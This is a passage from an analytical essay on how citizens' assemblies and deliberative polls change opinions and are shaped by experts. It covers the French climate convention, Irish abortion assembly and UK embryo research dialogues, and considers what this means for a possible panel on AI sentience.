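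τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means that no pair changed places, and a τ of 0 means that half of them did.

*Beyond Polarization* applied this measure to two large online deliberative polls that Stanford ran with Meta, in 2022 on the metaverse and in 2023 on generative AI. In 2022, the median τ across questions was 0.248 for participants and 0.296 for controls. In 2023, it was 0.327 for participants and 0.385 for controls. Participants' rankings changed more than controls' on 69 of 71 questions in the first poll and 41 of 44 in the second.

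The difference is very consistent but small. In 2022, participants kept about 62% of pairs in the same order on a typical question, compared with 65% for controls. Most of the mixing would therefore have happened without deliberation, which shows how unsettled people's opinions on these subjects were. The extra mixing could come from careful reconsideration or from people feeling less sure and answering more erratically.

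Changes in disagreement are stronger evidence against uniform pressure to conform. Among the controls, opinions became less spread out on almost every question. Among participants, disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022, but on only four of the 44 in 2023. These calculations leave out anyone who answered "no opinion" in either survey. A panel on AI sentience might include many such people, and forming an opinion for the first time may be the most important change for them.

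The transcripts of a third poll, held with 38 American colleges and universities in 2021, give some idea of what changes people's opinions. When a group's statements were one point more supportive of a proposal on a scale from 0 to 2, the group's average support typically rose by 1.6 points more on a scale from 0 to 10. Among members who said nothing about the proposal, the difference was 1.2 points. The link was stronger in groups whose members justified their positions better, but introducing new ideas made no detectable difference.

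The language model that scored the transcripts measured justification by whether a statement included "examples or anecdotes to support the speaker's point". A story about a chatbot that begged its user not to close the window would score well, although it is poor evidence that the chatbot can suffer. A link between these scores and changes of opinion therefore would not show that good reasons persuaded people. The discussion also may not have caused the changes, since the briefing may have already persuaded some people, who then argued for their new view.

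### Who changes and who learns

In *When do deliberative citizens change their opinions?* (2016), Suiter, Farrell and O'Malley used data from an Irish assembly and found some evidence that members under 65 with a middling level of knowledge were the most likely to change their views. They also found that deliberation worked better in groups with varied members. The political scientist Marina Lindell cites this study, among others, as suggesting that people who know less change more, which is not quite what it found. One plausible explanation for the Irish pattern is that people who know very little struggle to use new information, while people who know a lot have already heard most of the arguments.

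If that is right, the effect of a briefing depends on how familiar people already are with the subject. Most members of an AI panel would probably start out knowing little about it. Learning the basics may make them easier to persuade, so a panel that stops there could end when its members are most persuadable. This is a reason to give AI panels more time than panels on immigration or tax, where people arrive with years of experience.

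Knobloch and Gastil's *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes* studied 15 Citizens' Initiative Reviews, in which panels of American voters examine a ballot measure and write a one-page guide to it. How members felt about the process was strongly related to how they rated its results, but only weakly related to whether their opinions changed. Measuring what members learnt requires a test, not just their praise for the event or, as with the Finnish participants, their feeling that they understood the subject better.

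The guides do seem to teach other voters something. Ársælsson and Gastil pooled 13 experiments with more than 10,000 voters, who answered true-or-false questions about a ballot measure after reading the panel's guide, the official voter guide or nothing. Reading the panel's guide improved knowledge fairly evenly across most groups, with slightly smaller gains for ethnic minorities and people in some income brackets. This partly answers Lafont's worry that the public would have to follow a panel blindly. But the experiments tested factual knowledge, and someone can know the facts about a measure without understanding why the panel supported it.

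### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues followed up America in One Room in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024). They combined answers on the 26 polarised proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), and repeated the policy questions in July 2020.

| Participants' average score | Before | Right after | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
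| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

About 70% of the shift on immigration had disappeared, as had around 85% of the shifts on the economy and foreign policy. When participants are compared with the control group, little of the weekend's effect on policy views seems to have lasted. The warmer feelings between the parties also faded.

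Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't undermine a panel's advice, since the panel's purpose is to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Participants later forget the details, return to their usual friends and news, and in this case live through a bitter election campaign. This defence is fair, because a judge's verdict keeps its value even if the judge can't recall the evidence a year later, and a partisan campaign doesn't give participants a balanced account of the arguments.

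Someone who gives up a view for good reasons should remember some of them. If her new opinion disappears after she leaves the group, it may have depended on social pressure, or she may have forgotten the arguments. To find out which, researchers could remind participants of the arguments they had found convincing and ask for their opinions again. If participants returned to the opinions they had formed in deliberation, those opinions were probably based on the arguments.

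Knowledge may last longer than opinions. Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions* reports that participants in a deliberation on the European single currency had kept what they learnt three months later. But *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2023) reviewed 60 studies of mini-publics' long-term effects on members and their effects on people who didn't take part, and found the evidence for most of these effects tentative.

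The weekend in Dallas may have had a lasting effect on voting. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among the participants and by 4 points among the controls. Participants were also following the campaign more closely, were more confident that their opinions were worth hearing, and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Fishkin and colleagues call this a civic awakening.

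Part of the gap probably existed before the weekend, because the participants were already slightly more liberal than the controls. Fishkin and colleagues tried to account for this by using the control group to predict each participant's vote from their characteristics and opinions in 2019. The predictions were accurate for most people but underestimated support for Biden among participants with middling policy views. So the weekend may well have affected some votes, though by less than the raw gap suggests. Even if it did, people can become more engaged in politics without forming better-informed opinions on the issues discussed in Dallas.

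### Who accepts the invitation

The participants had agreed to spend a weekend in Dallas, whereas the controls only had to fill in questionnaires. Compared with the controls, 11 percentage points fewer participants had no education beyond high school, 9 points fewer owned homes and 8 points fewer were white. But the two groups were about equally willing at the start to say that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. They also did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions.

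That makes the comparison between the two groups more trustworthy, but as with Austria's Good Council, people who turned down the invitation might have reacted differently. Organisers of deliberative polls generally struggle to recruit people who know or care little about the topic. A briefing might influence these people the most, or they might be the hardest to interest in it.

To test whether people who are keen to attend an AI panel respond differently from others, organisers could offer a much larger payment to a randomly chosen half of the people they invite, so that some attend only for the money. If opinions in the better-paid half shifted by about the same amount as in the other half, the panel's opinions would probably be a reasonable guide to what the wider public would think after the same briefing. If they shifted much less, or in a different direction, the panel would mainly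 represent people who enjoy discussing AI in their free time.

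## Case studies of expert influence and capture

Researchers who sit in on a panel's meetings, interview the witnesses and compare successive drafts can sometimes tell who changed the members' minds. Nobody reruns an assembly with different advisers, so this evidence can't prove cause and effect as an experiment can. But observers notice things that questionnaires don't cover, such as an adviser talking a small group out of an idea.

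Panel members rely on other people to frame the question, list the options, choose the witnesses, answer questions and write up the results. Influence at any of these points can be proper. For example, an expert who explains that developers can train a chatbot to deny having feelings will probably change how much weight members give to its denials, and it should change. Influence becomes expert capture when the outcome follows the views or interests of the experts, organisers or sponsors instead of the members' own weighing of reasons.

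Newig's *Does Expert Input Unduly Shape Citizens' Assemblies?* reviewed 92 empirical studies and found substantial evidence that expert input affects what mini-publics recommend. Newig doesn't regard this as a problem in itself. Experts exert influence through their framing of issues, their greater knowledge, members' deference to authority, and the agenda and facilitators. Their influence is strongest when time is short, the subject is highly technical, and organisers choose experts without explanation or from a narrow range. Members who have plenty of time, hear competing experts and work with neutral facilitators consistently show that they can reinterpret what experts tell them and judge for themselves.

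The review's abstract doesn't give the number of studies behind each finding or the size of the effects. It is also hard to tell which feature is responsible, since organisers who pay for extra days probably also choose experts more carefully. A panel on AI would have to be technical, so it would need the other protections more than most panels do.

### Framing the question

In 2019 the French government asked 150 people chosen by lot how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". The Citizens' Convention for Climate followed months of protest by the Yellow Vests, partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send its proposals "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or to the government. Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues (2022), in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy*,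 report on the convention, which a team of 30 researchers observed over nine months.

The convention had an unusual number of supervisors. A governance committee set the agenda and invited the speakers. The prime minister named its two co-chairs, both from think tanks, who appointed 13 other members. Nineteen technical advisers commented on the convention members' proposals, six lawyers turned them into legal text, three guarantors monitored the fairness of the process, and a team of facilitators ran the discussions.

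A frame is legitimate if it makes the question manageable and members can see what it leaves out and change it, but it is a means of capture if it quietly removes answers the framers dislike. A sign of capture is that a subject many outsiders consider central never appears on the programme, or that the organisers turned down a request to discuss it.

The governance committee divided the members into five groups, on housing, transport, food, consumption, and work and production. All five concern the demand for energy, so the convention largely passed over its supply, including nuclear power. Giraudet and colleagues don't accuse the committee of protecting anyone's position, and the grouping may have just been a convenient way to split up a huge subject. But it gave members little occasion to discuss nuclear power, which made them unlikely to recommend either more or less of it.

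Members changed the convention's agenda on the carbon tax. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey favoured raising it. In the second, while economists were explaining the arguments for and against, a few members angrily interrupted to say that they weren't there to make up for the government's failures. The convention dropped the subject, and in the final session 57% of those voting backed a five-year moratorium before any discussion of an increase.

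This shows that experts couldn't keep a policy on the agenda against determined opposition. It is weaker evidence of informed judgment, because a handful of people cut the discussion short for everyone else. Members of an AI panel could avoid their experts' influence in the same way, by refusing to hear any more about machine feelings, without becoming better informed.

Whoever pays for a panel can also narrow its question before participants are invited. Curato's *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies* summarises her research with Lucy Parry, which drew on 62 interviews with people in the field. Some commissioning bodies set narrow remits or restrict the choice of experts. Organisations that run panels sometimes felt compelled to accept projects with too little time or an outcome decided in advance, because refusing could threaten their finances.

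Observers at the meetings would not see this influence. The evidence would be in the contract and in earlier drafts of the question. Suppose a ministry changed "Should companies build AI systems that may be sentient?" to "How can companies build them responsibly?" The final wording might look neutral to anyone who hadn't seen the first version.

### Listing the options

For Climate Assembly UK, a 2020 assembly on how the country could reach net zero emissions, experts drew up a short list of proposals in each policy area, and members discussed and voted on them. Birch compares these lists with political parties' proposals at the time. The Green Party wanted a carbon tax of £500 a tonne by 2030, a universal basic income and a "green" version of quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money to buy assets. As far as Birch could tell, nobody put that plan to the assembly.

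He also complains that some options were too vague to guide policy. Almost all members (99%) endorsed "forests and better forest management". Every party supported forests at the 2019 election, but the Conservatives promised to plant 30 million trees a year and Labour 100 million, and the assembly's vote didn't favour either figure. An AI panel could reach a similar result by endorsing "responsible development".

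Someone has to shorten the list of options, because a panel has only a few days and options need detail to be useful. Leaving out an option is legitimate if the organisers publish a reason, such as cost or the limits of the panel's remit, and members can ask to restore it. It looks more like capture if the missing options all lie on one side of the debate and no one explains why. By that standard, Birch's evidence suggests capture but doesn't prove it. Basic income and monetary reform may have fallen outside the assembly's question, but a high carbon tax is harder to exclude on those grounds. Settling the matter would require the experts' longer list and their reasons for each deletion.

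The French convention had no such list. Members developed their own proposals, and some went well beyond what most experts had suggested, such as lower speed limits on motorways. Others went beyond what the prime minister had asked for, such as making "ecocide", the severe destruction of nature, a crime. But members then needed much more help to turn their ideas into workable laws. Letting members develop their own proposals therefore shifts influence from the people who would have drawn up a list to those who help with the drafting.

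### Choosing the witnesses

*Experts and evidence in deliberation* (Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with all seven people who gave evidence to the three Scottish juries on wind farms. The organisers approached 25 candidates suggested by a stewarding board to get these seven, and one of the seven was a board member, because they could find nobody else. Two-thirds of the candidates said they didn't have time. No women gave evidence, although the organisers had invited several. All three witnesses who spoke in favour of wind power worked for a renewable energy company or a trade body.

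The organisers covered expenses but paid no fees, so the speakers must have had some other motive for coming. This can narrow the range of speakers even if nobody intends it. If a panel on AI asked experts to speak unpaid on Saturdays, company staff and committed campaigners would probably be the first to agree, while a researcher with no firm view on machine sentience might well decline.

A speaker programme shaped by capture could look the same as one shaped by bad luck. The organisers' correspondence would help tell them apart, because it would show whom they invited, who declined, and which speakers the members requested but never got. At the French convention, the governance committee didn't consistently explain its choice of speakers or distinguish academic experts from advocates. Several times, members asked for a particular speaker and the committee didn't follow up.

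The Scottish juries began with a "neutral" witness, whom the organisers had asked to explain the background "rather as a teacher might". Jurors found him helpful, but they and the other witnesses questioned his neutrality. One complaint was that there was "nobody to cross-examine him". The organisers of Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Reviews also had particular trouble finding neutral speakers.

The introductory speaker has more influence than the label suggests, because everyone afterwards uses the terms he or she supplies. One speaker might describe a language model as a program that predicts the next word, while another might say that it forms internal representations of the world. Both descriptions would be accurate, but they would give members different starting points. Having two introductory speakers describe the same system in their own ways would at least alert members to the choice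 of description.

### Answering questions

Experts inform members by answering their questions and telling them where the evidence ends and opinion begins, but steer them when they use authority to end discussion. Roberts and colleagues mention that witnesses often use phrases such as "you can't argue with the facts" and "the science says", which discourage people from thinking further. A recording would preserve such phrases and any unanswered questions.

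At least three of the Scottish witnesses thought their job was to educate the jurors, and four doubted that the jurors could learn much. They all believed that their own evidence was sound and that other people's wasn't. The organisers asked to see the witnesses' slides in advance, but none of the witnesses sent them.

The jurors seem to have done better than the witnesses expected. They mostly asked questions to learn more and check their understanding, and the demanding questioning surprised several witnesses. Afterwards, 97% of the jurors said they would take part in something similar again, while most of the witnesses said they probably wouldn't.

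No witnesses attended the second day. Two of the organisers acted as "information officers", who used the handbook and the presentations to answer questions. They also stepped in occasionally when the group seemed to be agreeing without much thought. Roberts and colleagues report that this deepened the discussion, but recognise that it gave the officers a lot of potential influence. If an officer on an AI panel questioned every agreement that chatbots feel nothing but let members agree unchallenged that chatbots might suffer, the group's view could shift without any outside expert in the room.

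At the French convention, experts usually spoke in turn, with no opportunity to challenge each other's evidence. Some advisers promoted or dismissed measures, though their job was only to assist. Members sometimes complained, and facilitators intervened inconsistently. A co-chair of the governance committee spoke as an expert. Some committee members and a guarantor also gave their own opinions on particular measures, which left the guarantor poorly placed to stop others from doing the same.

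### Writing the text

Between sessions, the French facilitators compiled the members' ideas, the technical advisers assessed them, and the lawyers put them into legal terms. Members started the next session from the reworked versions. They submitted a 460-page report with extensive legal appendices, which lay people could not have written alone.

Drafting becomes capture when it changes the members' intention instead of making it workable. Capture is easiest to look for at this stage, because someone can compare the draft with what the group asked for. When members of the housing group made this comparison with a 34-page text from the technical advisers, they found it full of bans, fines and penalties, although they had wanted to try incentives first and were reluctant to coerce individuals. They complained, and the advisers corrected it. Fifteen votes against the lawyers' wording of a measure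 were also enough to reject it, and the 68 members at an online session rejected five of 95 texts.

Giraudet and colleagues report a survey from the final session in which 63 members described what the various bodies had done.

| Members who said that these people... | Facilitators | Legal and technical advisers | Invited experts | Governance committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped clarify the members' intentions | 52 | 42 | 48 | 33 |
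| Were directly involved in forming intentions and objectives | 21 | 20 | 13 | 5 |
| Proposed measures the members hadn't thought of | 10 | 16 | 27 | 7 |

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that the steering bodies were important in refining proposals but had a limited role in originating them. The figures for invited experts are less reassuring, since 27 of the 63 members credited them with new measures. That isn't necessarily a problem, because a panel may well want ideas it would not have had on its own.

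The middle row is more worrying. Roberts and colleagues describe the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view that citizens should choose the aims of a policy and leave the means to experts. A third of these members said that facilitators had been directly involved in forming intentions and objectives, though facilitators aren't supposed to have a view on policy. Perhaps members only meant that facilitators had helped them put vague aims into words. A survey can't show whether facilitators shaped the aims or only helped word them, but recordings of the small groups might.

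### Whose proposals were they?

In the final session, members approved 149 measures and rejected only one, a cut in the working week from 35 to 28 hours. They voted on the measures in 44 blocks of one to 13. Among the approved blocks, lower speed limits on motorways received 60% of the vote, and the others received between 85% and 100%.

The voting procedure helped to produce the strong agreement that these votes appear to show. A member who disliked one measure in a block of 13 had to accept it or reject the other 12 as well. The organisers announced the voting rules only a few hours beforehand, and many members objected to voting by block. Each member had helped to develop only about a fifth of the measures and mostly had to trust the other groups' work on the rest. The members surveyed rated their confidence in that work at 7.8 out of 10 on average. The facilitators had also preferred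 seeking consensus to holding interim votes, so members had few chances to see how many others shared their doubts.

Members also voted without knowing whether the whole package would reach the 40% target, because nobody had calculated it. The technical advisers rated each block's effect on emissions as low, medium or high, and shared the ratings only days before the vote. Members would have lacked one of the facts most relevant to their task even if every idea had been their own.

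Giraudet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the members retained full responsibility for the result, and that the organisers and experts had considerable influence but left the members' agency, creativity and freedom of choice intact. As evidence, they cite the carbon tax, the proposals that went beyond the mandate, and the committee's decision to abolish a separate group on cross-cutting issues after members objected. Prominent organisers also encouraged members to call for referendums, but majorities of 60–80% refused to do so for the technical measures, partly because they thought the public would be less well informed than they were.

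In all these cases, members noticed the pressure and resisted it. The cases can't show how much influence went unnoticed, through speakers who never came or subjects no group covered. Members could also defy the experts on a few prominent issues while depending on them for most of a long report. Giraudet and colleagues think some measures, particularly those on buildings and European farm policy, strongly reflected expert views.

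One recommendation in particular seems to reflect the influence of an interested party. The Economic, Social and Environmental Council, a consultative assembly, hosted the convention and had members on its governance committee. Macron had talked of replacing the council with a new chamber. The convention's report recommended turning the council into a chamber for public participation, which had no direct connection with cutting emissions. The convention's members may have liked the idea themselves, but someone would have to trace how it got into the report to find out.

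Of the observers who wrote the paper, Jean-Michel Fourniau sat on the governance committee, and Landemore is a leading advocate of giving such assemblies more power. They write frankly about the organisers' failings, so their backgrounds are a reason to treat the paper with caution but not to dismiss it.

The members seem to have controlled the general direction while experts supplied much of the detail. That may be good enough for a speed limit, which anyone can understand. It would be much less satisfactory for a licence to create potentially sentient AI, because the scheme's reach depends almost entirely on how it defines the systems it covers, and members would leave that definition to an engineer and a lawyer.

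### Whether a panel is worth capturing

Some political theorists expect capture to get worse if panels gain real power. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, Bagg (2022) warns that having more people take part more directly in decisions doesn't by itself prevent elite capture. Most proposals for sortition (choosing people for public roles by lot) would have ordinary people make laws, which Bagg considers a weakness because the task is so open-ended. The University of Oxford's *Citizen juries for government decisions could curb corruption, new research suggests* describes his alternative, a "citizen oversight jury" that checks and approves legislation from elected leaders. Choosing its members at random would block some of the unofficial ways wealthy people influence policy.

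Landa and Pevnick (2020) observe in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* that critics of sortition have usually focused on whether ordinary people are competent. Inexperience creates another danger, because interest groups, or the newcomers' own advisers, may find them easier to manipulate than professional politicians.

The philosopher Alexander Guerrero would go much further than an advisory panel. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Lottocracy* explains that he would create separate bodies of 450 members to decide policy in areas such as health care, trade and education. He regards the failures of electoral democracy as endemic, which Landa and Pevnick dispute in a later work. Boston Review's *Lottocracy* points out that interest groups could reward randomly selected legislators with well-paid jobs afterwards, just as they reward elected ones. Guerrero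 proposes safeguards, but the reviewer replies that these might work equally well for elected politicians. Temporary panel members can also have political ambitions. At least six members of the French convention later joined leading parties and stood for election, which suggests that some had political careers to consider, though it is not evidence of corruption.

There are few known cases of panel capture. The usual explanation, which is a fair one, is that panels have rarely had enough power to be worth capturing. Giraudet and colleagues describe them as mostly inconsequential so far, with politicians picking the recommendations they like. This offers little reassurance to anyone who wants panels to have more power, because a panel that lobbyists have never tried to capture has not shown whether it would resist them.

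The French convention came closer to a real test because of Macron's promise, but opponents of a measure could still fight it after the convention had proposed it. Macron rejected three measures outright, and the rest went through long negotiations involving lobbyists, ministers and parliament. The government estimated that its bill would deliver between half and two-thirds of the target. An industry that can weaken a proposal at that stage has less need to influence the people who wrote it. Panels should also be compared with parliaments, whose members rely heavily on experts and lobbyists too, so a panel can be an improvement without being immune to capture.

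There would be much more to gain from capturing an assembly with the powers that Landemore and Tang want. If its threshold for dangerous AI determined whether a company could release a system worth billions, the company would have a strong reason to influence the assembly's briefing. The company would also employ many of the people best qualified to give that briefing, and Meta has already helped to run deliberative polls on its own field. Bagg's argument suggests giving such an assembly a narrow task, such as approving or rejecting a threshold that others have proposed. But that would again give more influence to whoever prepares the proposal.

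### How well the remedies work

Organisers most often guard against one-sided experts by inviting experts with opposing views. Newig's review supports this approach, and Roberts and colleagues quote Fishkin's observation that participants "feel freer to examine the issue for themselves" once they learn that experts disagree. Results from the Irish pilot assembly also suggest that the approach helps, since the clearest effects were on questions where the two experts agreed. The Finnish test of whether the order in which experts appeared mattered found no systematic effect, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one.

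All the Scottish witnesses Roberts and colleagues interviewed disliked having one speaker for and one against. Most thought that a complex issue has more than two sides, and three said that the debate got in the way of learning. Two opponents also leave their shared assumptions unchallenged. For example, they might disagree about whether AI is likely to cause a catastrophe while both assuming that companies will keep building more powerful systems. Roberts and colleagues recommend having several witnesses answer questions together as a panel, which would make it easier to include someone who rejects the shared assumption.

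Nobody seems to have tested Birch's proposal to let outsiders force extra options onto the list. The French convention tried something weaker, a website where anyone could make suggestions. Members used almost none of the 3,400 or so it received. They already had too much to read, and Giraudet and colleagues suspect that they gave little weight to contributors they couldn't identify. Outsiders therefore probably need the right to add options, as Birch proposes, and not just an invitation to suggest them. But a large AI company could submit a dozen polished options in the time it took a small charity to write one, so a limit on the number from each organisation would help.

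Members can also choose the experts themselves. Roberts and colleagues rank ways of selecting witnesses, with recommendations from the body that commissioned the panel as the least preferable and participants finding their own as the most. They admit that participants new to a subject may choose people who support what they already believe. As a compromise, most of the longer processes they examined had organisers choose the early speakers and members choose some of the later ones. Members of South Australia's nuclear jury chose from a long list of candidates.

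The members of the Dutch climate assembly, which met between January and September 2025, had more control. As far as possible, they decided what information they wanted and which experts and interested parties to invite. *The Experts the People Want*, by Jacobs, Sipma and Praprotnik, uses that assembly in a survey experiment on public trust. Half the respondents read that members had chosen their information and experts, and the other half read only that experts had informed the members. The abstract does not give the result.

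Even a clear increase in trust wouldn't show that the Dutch members had judged more independently. To test that, researchers would have to compare the reasons and recommendations of similar panels, only some of which chose their own experts. Until someone does, the case for letting members choose rests mainly on the plausible idea that organisers shouldn't control everything they hear. On a panel about AI, members could choose from a list that states each candidate's position and sources of income, with a few places left for people who aren't on it.

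Publishing the records would make all the other safeguards easier to check, but it can conflict with protection from lobbyists. From the sixth session, the French governance committee kept the group discussions and drafting confidential so that outsiders couldn't influence the text. This also hid the advisers' work when they were writing the most. Organisers could avoid much of the conflict by keeping drafts private until the final vote, then publishing every version and noting who asked for each change.

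## Panels on embryos, fetuses and animals

Lay panels in Ireland and Britain have deliberated about abortion, embryo research and animal farming. These topics directly raise the question of who or what deserves moral consideration, which panels on climate policy or wind farms rarely have to consider. The Irish and British panels are therefore the closest completed tests of how a panel would handle the moral status of AI. Their members mostly decided what people may do to a being without deciding what the being is.

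| Panel | Members | Time | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish Citizens' Assembly, 2016–2017 | 99 and a chair | Five weekends | The constitution's protection of the unborn | Four ballots |
| UK farm animal dialogue, 2022 | 80 | Four weekend workshops | Genome editing of farm animals | Report of participants' views |
| UK embryo dialogue, 2023 | 70 | Over 15 hours for most | Embryo research and its 14-day limit | Report of participants' views |
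| RSPCA assembly, England and Wales, 2025 | 44 | About 25 hours | The future of animal welfare | Votes with a 75% threshold |
| UK embryo summit, 2026 | About 100 | Six sessions | Whether to keep, move or replace the limit | Agreed principles |

### Voting on abortion without defining the fetus

In 1983 Irish voters added Article 40.3.3 to their constitution, acknowledging "the right to life of the unborn" with due regard to the mother's equal right to life. Parliament later asked the Citizens' Assembly, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, to consider whether to change the article. Laffoy told the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2017) that she had chosen speakers who could give Assembly members impartial facts, except on ethics. On that topic, members first heard an overview of moral reasoning, then the pro-life and pro-choice cases on the moral status of the fetus and women's reproductive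 autonomy.

Members also asked to hear from women affected by the article, so the Citizens' Assembly played recorded interviews with six of them. The article protected both pregnant women and fetuses, but only the women could give testimony.

At the final weekend, in April 2017, members voted in a series of ballots, each of which depended on the one before. In the first, 87% voted against keeping the article in full. In the second, members chose by 50 votes to 39 to amend or replace the article rather than delete it. According to The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion*, some of them said they had relied on advice from Laffoy, who refused to run the ballot again. The worry was that the unborn might still have "implied rights" under the constitution if the article were simply deleted. The news site The Journal reported that Laffoy later told politicians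 this may have influenced the members. Lay people have good reason to trust a judge on a point like that, but the assembly would have recommended deletion if six members had switched sides, so one expert's advice may have decided the vote.

The third ballot let members say whether the unborn have rights. They could recommend a new article that dealt directly with abortion, "any rights of the unborn" and any rights of the pregnant woman, or one that left the matter to parliament. The Journal reports that 57% chose to leave it to parliament. Members then voted on a list of possible grounds for abortion, with time limits. They had added socio-economic reasons to the list. On this last ballot, 64% said that abortion should be lawful without any restriction as to reasons.

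Members did not vote on whether a fetus is a person. They came closest to that question at an earlier session on moral status. Catholics for Choice, which campaigns for abortion rights, reports that 14 tables discussed whether the right to life of the unborn should keep its existing protection, and that facilitators at ten of them reported a "No". Someone could give that answer because they think an early fetus has no moral status, or because they think it matters as much as an adult but that no woman should have to carry it against her will. Birch similarly separates these issues, arguing that the ethics of abortion depend mainly on personhood and bodily autonomy, and that abortion does not become wrong at the point when a fetus becomes sentient.

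Members kept mostly to their question and put their wider concerns into five additional recommendations, which The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly publishes additional recommendations on the Eighth Amendment* (2017) describes as separate from the main ones. Members voted only at the end, so we can't tell from the ballots how many changed their minds. Their final position was fairly close to the public's, as 66% of voters supported repeal in the 2018 referendum. But voters answered a simpler question and had already been through a referendum campaign.

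### Where embryo research should stop

UK law lets scientists grow a human embryo for research until 14 days after fertilisation or until the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that marks where the body will form. When parliament set the limit in 1990, nobody could keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for 14 days. Scientists now believe they could keep one alive for longer than that.

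Hopkins Van Mil's *Public dialogue on research involving early human embryos* (2023) describes how 70 people discussed such research and the limit on it. The organisers recruited participants by quota rather than by lottery, and deliberately included people who opposed embryo research. Nineteen participants had experience of fertility treatment, repeated miscarriage or long-term illness. The speakers included scientists, ethicists, philosophers and regulators, and participants could also watch films that included opponents.

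One of the two funders, the Human Developmental Biology Initiative, had a clear interest in the outcome because it is a consortium of laboratories, several of which work on early embryos. The other was Sciencewise, a public programme that supports dialogues on science policy. The stated aim was to find the conditions under which embryo research "can be used to its fullest in the future", which presupposes that the research should continue. Some participants were suspicious and asked whether the research had commercial funding.

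At the start, 38 of the 70 participants supported research on embryos within the existing limit, 15 opposed it and 17 did neither. Only 18 had heard of the 14-day rule. Hopkins Van Mil gives no matching count for the end, so nobody can calculate how far opinion moved. It reports that "many" participants came to support some extension or change. It defines "many" as all or almost all, but also describes a few who wanted no change and others who remained uncertain. The Babraham Institute (2023), a research centre whose staff helped to manage the dialogue, publicised the result as public support for extending the rule. That support came with many conditions, which are hard to fit in a headline, and nobody can check the claim without a final count.

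The experts' language clearly had some influence. Speakers called the period between 14 and 28 days, about which scientists know little, "the black box". Participants took up the phrase, and many came to see opening the box as a reason in itself to extend the limit. A speaker could have described the same gap in knowledge without suggesting that it held something to unlock. A few participants also deferred openly. One supported 28 days because people who knew more had suggested it, and added, "I don't have a benchmark myself".

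Others were less convinced, and asked how many scientists wanted the change and why anyone needed a longer limit before finishing the research that the current one allows. The northern group leaned towards a 28-day limit, while the southern group preferred an extension of three or four days followed by a review. Both groups followed the same programme, so the briefing allowed different conclusions, although with only 21 members in each group, the difference could be chance.

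Unlike the Irish members, these participants talked at length about what an embryo is, but they never agreed. One Catholic believed that life began at conception, while another had been through fertility treatment "with a clear conscience". One Muslim participant dated the arrival of the soul to day 42, and another to about 12 weeks. A briefing on cell biology could hardly settle these disagreements. Some participants did change their minds about what scientists should be allowed to do. One had opposed an extension because an embryo "could potentially be a baby", but decided after hearing about childhood cancer and miscarriage that the benefits outweighed this concern. That participant didn't report changing their view of the embryo itself.

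Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) reports on a later, larger exercise, in which about 100 people met for six sessions in February and March 2026, after 129 others had taken part in separate community discussions. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that examines ethical questions in medicine and biology, commissioned the exercise with Sciencewise. Participants considered whether to keep the 14-day limit on embryo research, move it or judge each project separately, but the organisers didn't ask them to vote. Most wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it. They also agreed that research must not continue to the point where an embryo becomes sentient or able to feel pain.

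In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a limit of 30 days. Its expert working group chose the number, and the recommended safeguards reflect principles the participants had agreed on. Birch would have let the citizens choose the policy, but here they supplied only the principles, which are compatible with 14 days, 30 days or several other limits.

*Reviewing the 14-day rule*, by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, shows that the group overseeing the dialogue included embryo researchers and fertility specialists. One of them, Peter Rugg-Gunn, had been scientific lead of the consortium behind the 2023 dialogue. The group did not represent only those fields, since a historian of science chaired it and other members came from law, ethics and interfaith work. The Council recorded close agreement in values between the summit and the community discussions. This is somewhat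 reassuring because the two had different formats, but the same organisations designed both.

The red line on sentience worked because experts could say roughly where it lies. Birch treats human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester, about two months after the proposed limit. He thinks the law could be considerably more liberal if its only aim were to avoid experiments on sentience candidates. Experts could therefore tell participants that a 30-day embryo is almost certainly on the permitted side of their line. If a panel drew the same line for AI, experts couldn't tell it which systems the line excludes, because they disagree about whether language models can feel anything.

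### Farm animals and the purpose of the technology

Sponsors often set a narrower question than the one participants want to answer. In two dialogues in 2021 and 2022, the Nuffield Council and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, asked lay people about genome editing in farm animals (changing an animal's DNA directly, for example to make it resistant to a disease). The first dialogue had 42 participants in three online workshops. The second, described in Basis Social's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publish Public Dialogue on the Genomic Editing*, had 80 participants in four weekend workshops, held while a bill on the technology was going through parliament.

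Nobody in this debate seriously doubts that pigs and cows can suffer, so participants had little need to decide the animals' moral status and concentrated on the purposes of genome editing. Basis Social's *Second major dialogue on genome editing* reports that the earlier group welcomed edits that would improve animals' welfare but was much less convinced by those that would provide more meat or keep it affordable. An edit that lets chickens resist disease could spare them suffering or let a farmer pack more of them into a shed. Participants in the larger dialogue also questioned intensive farming itself. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that promotes public debate on genetics, notes that they wanted the government to clarify its overall plan for the future of food.

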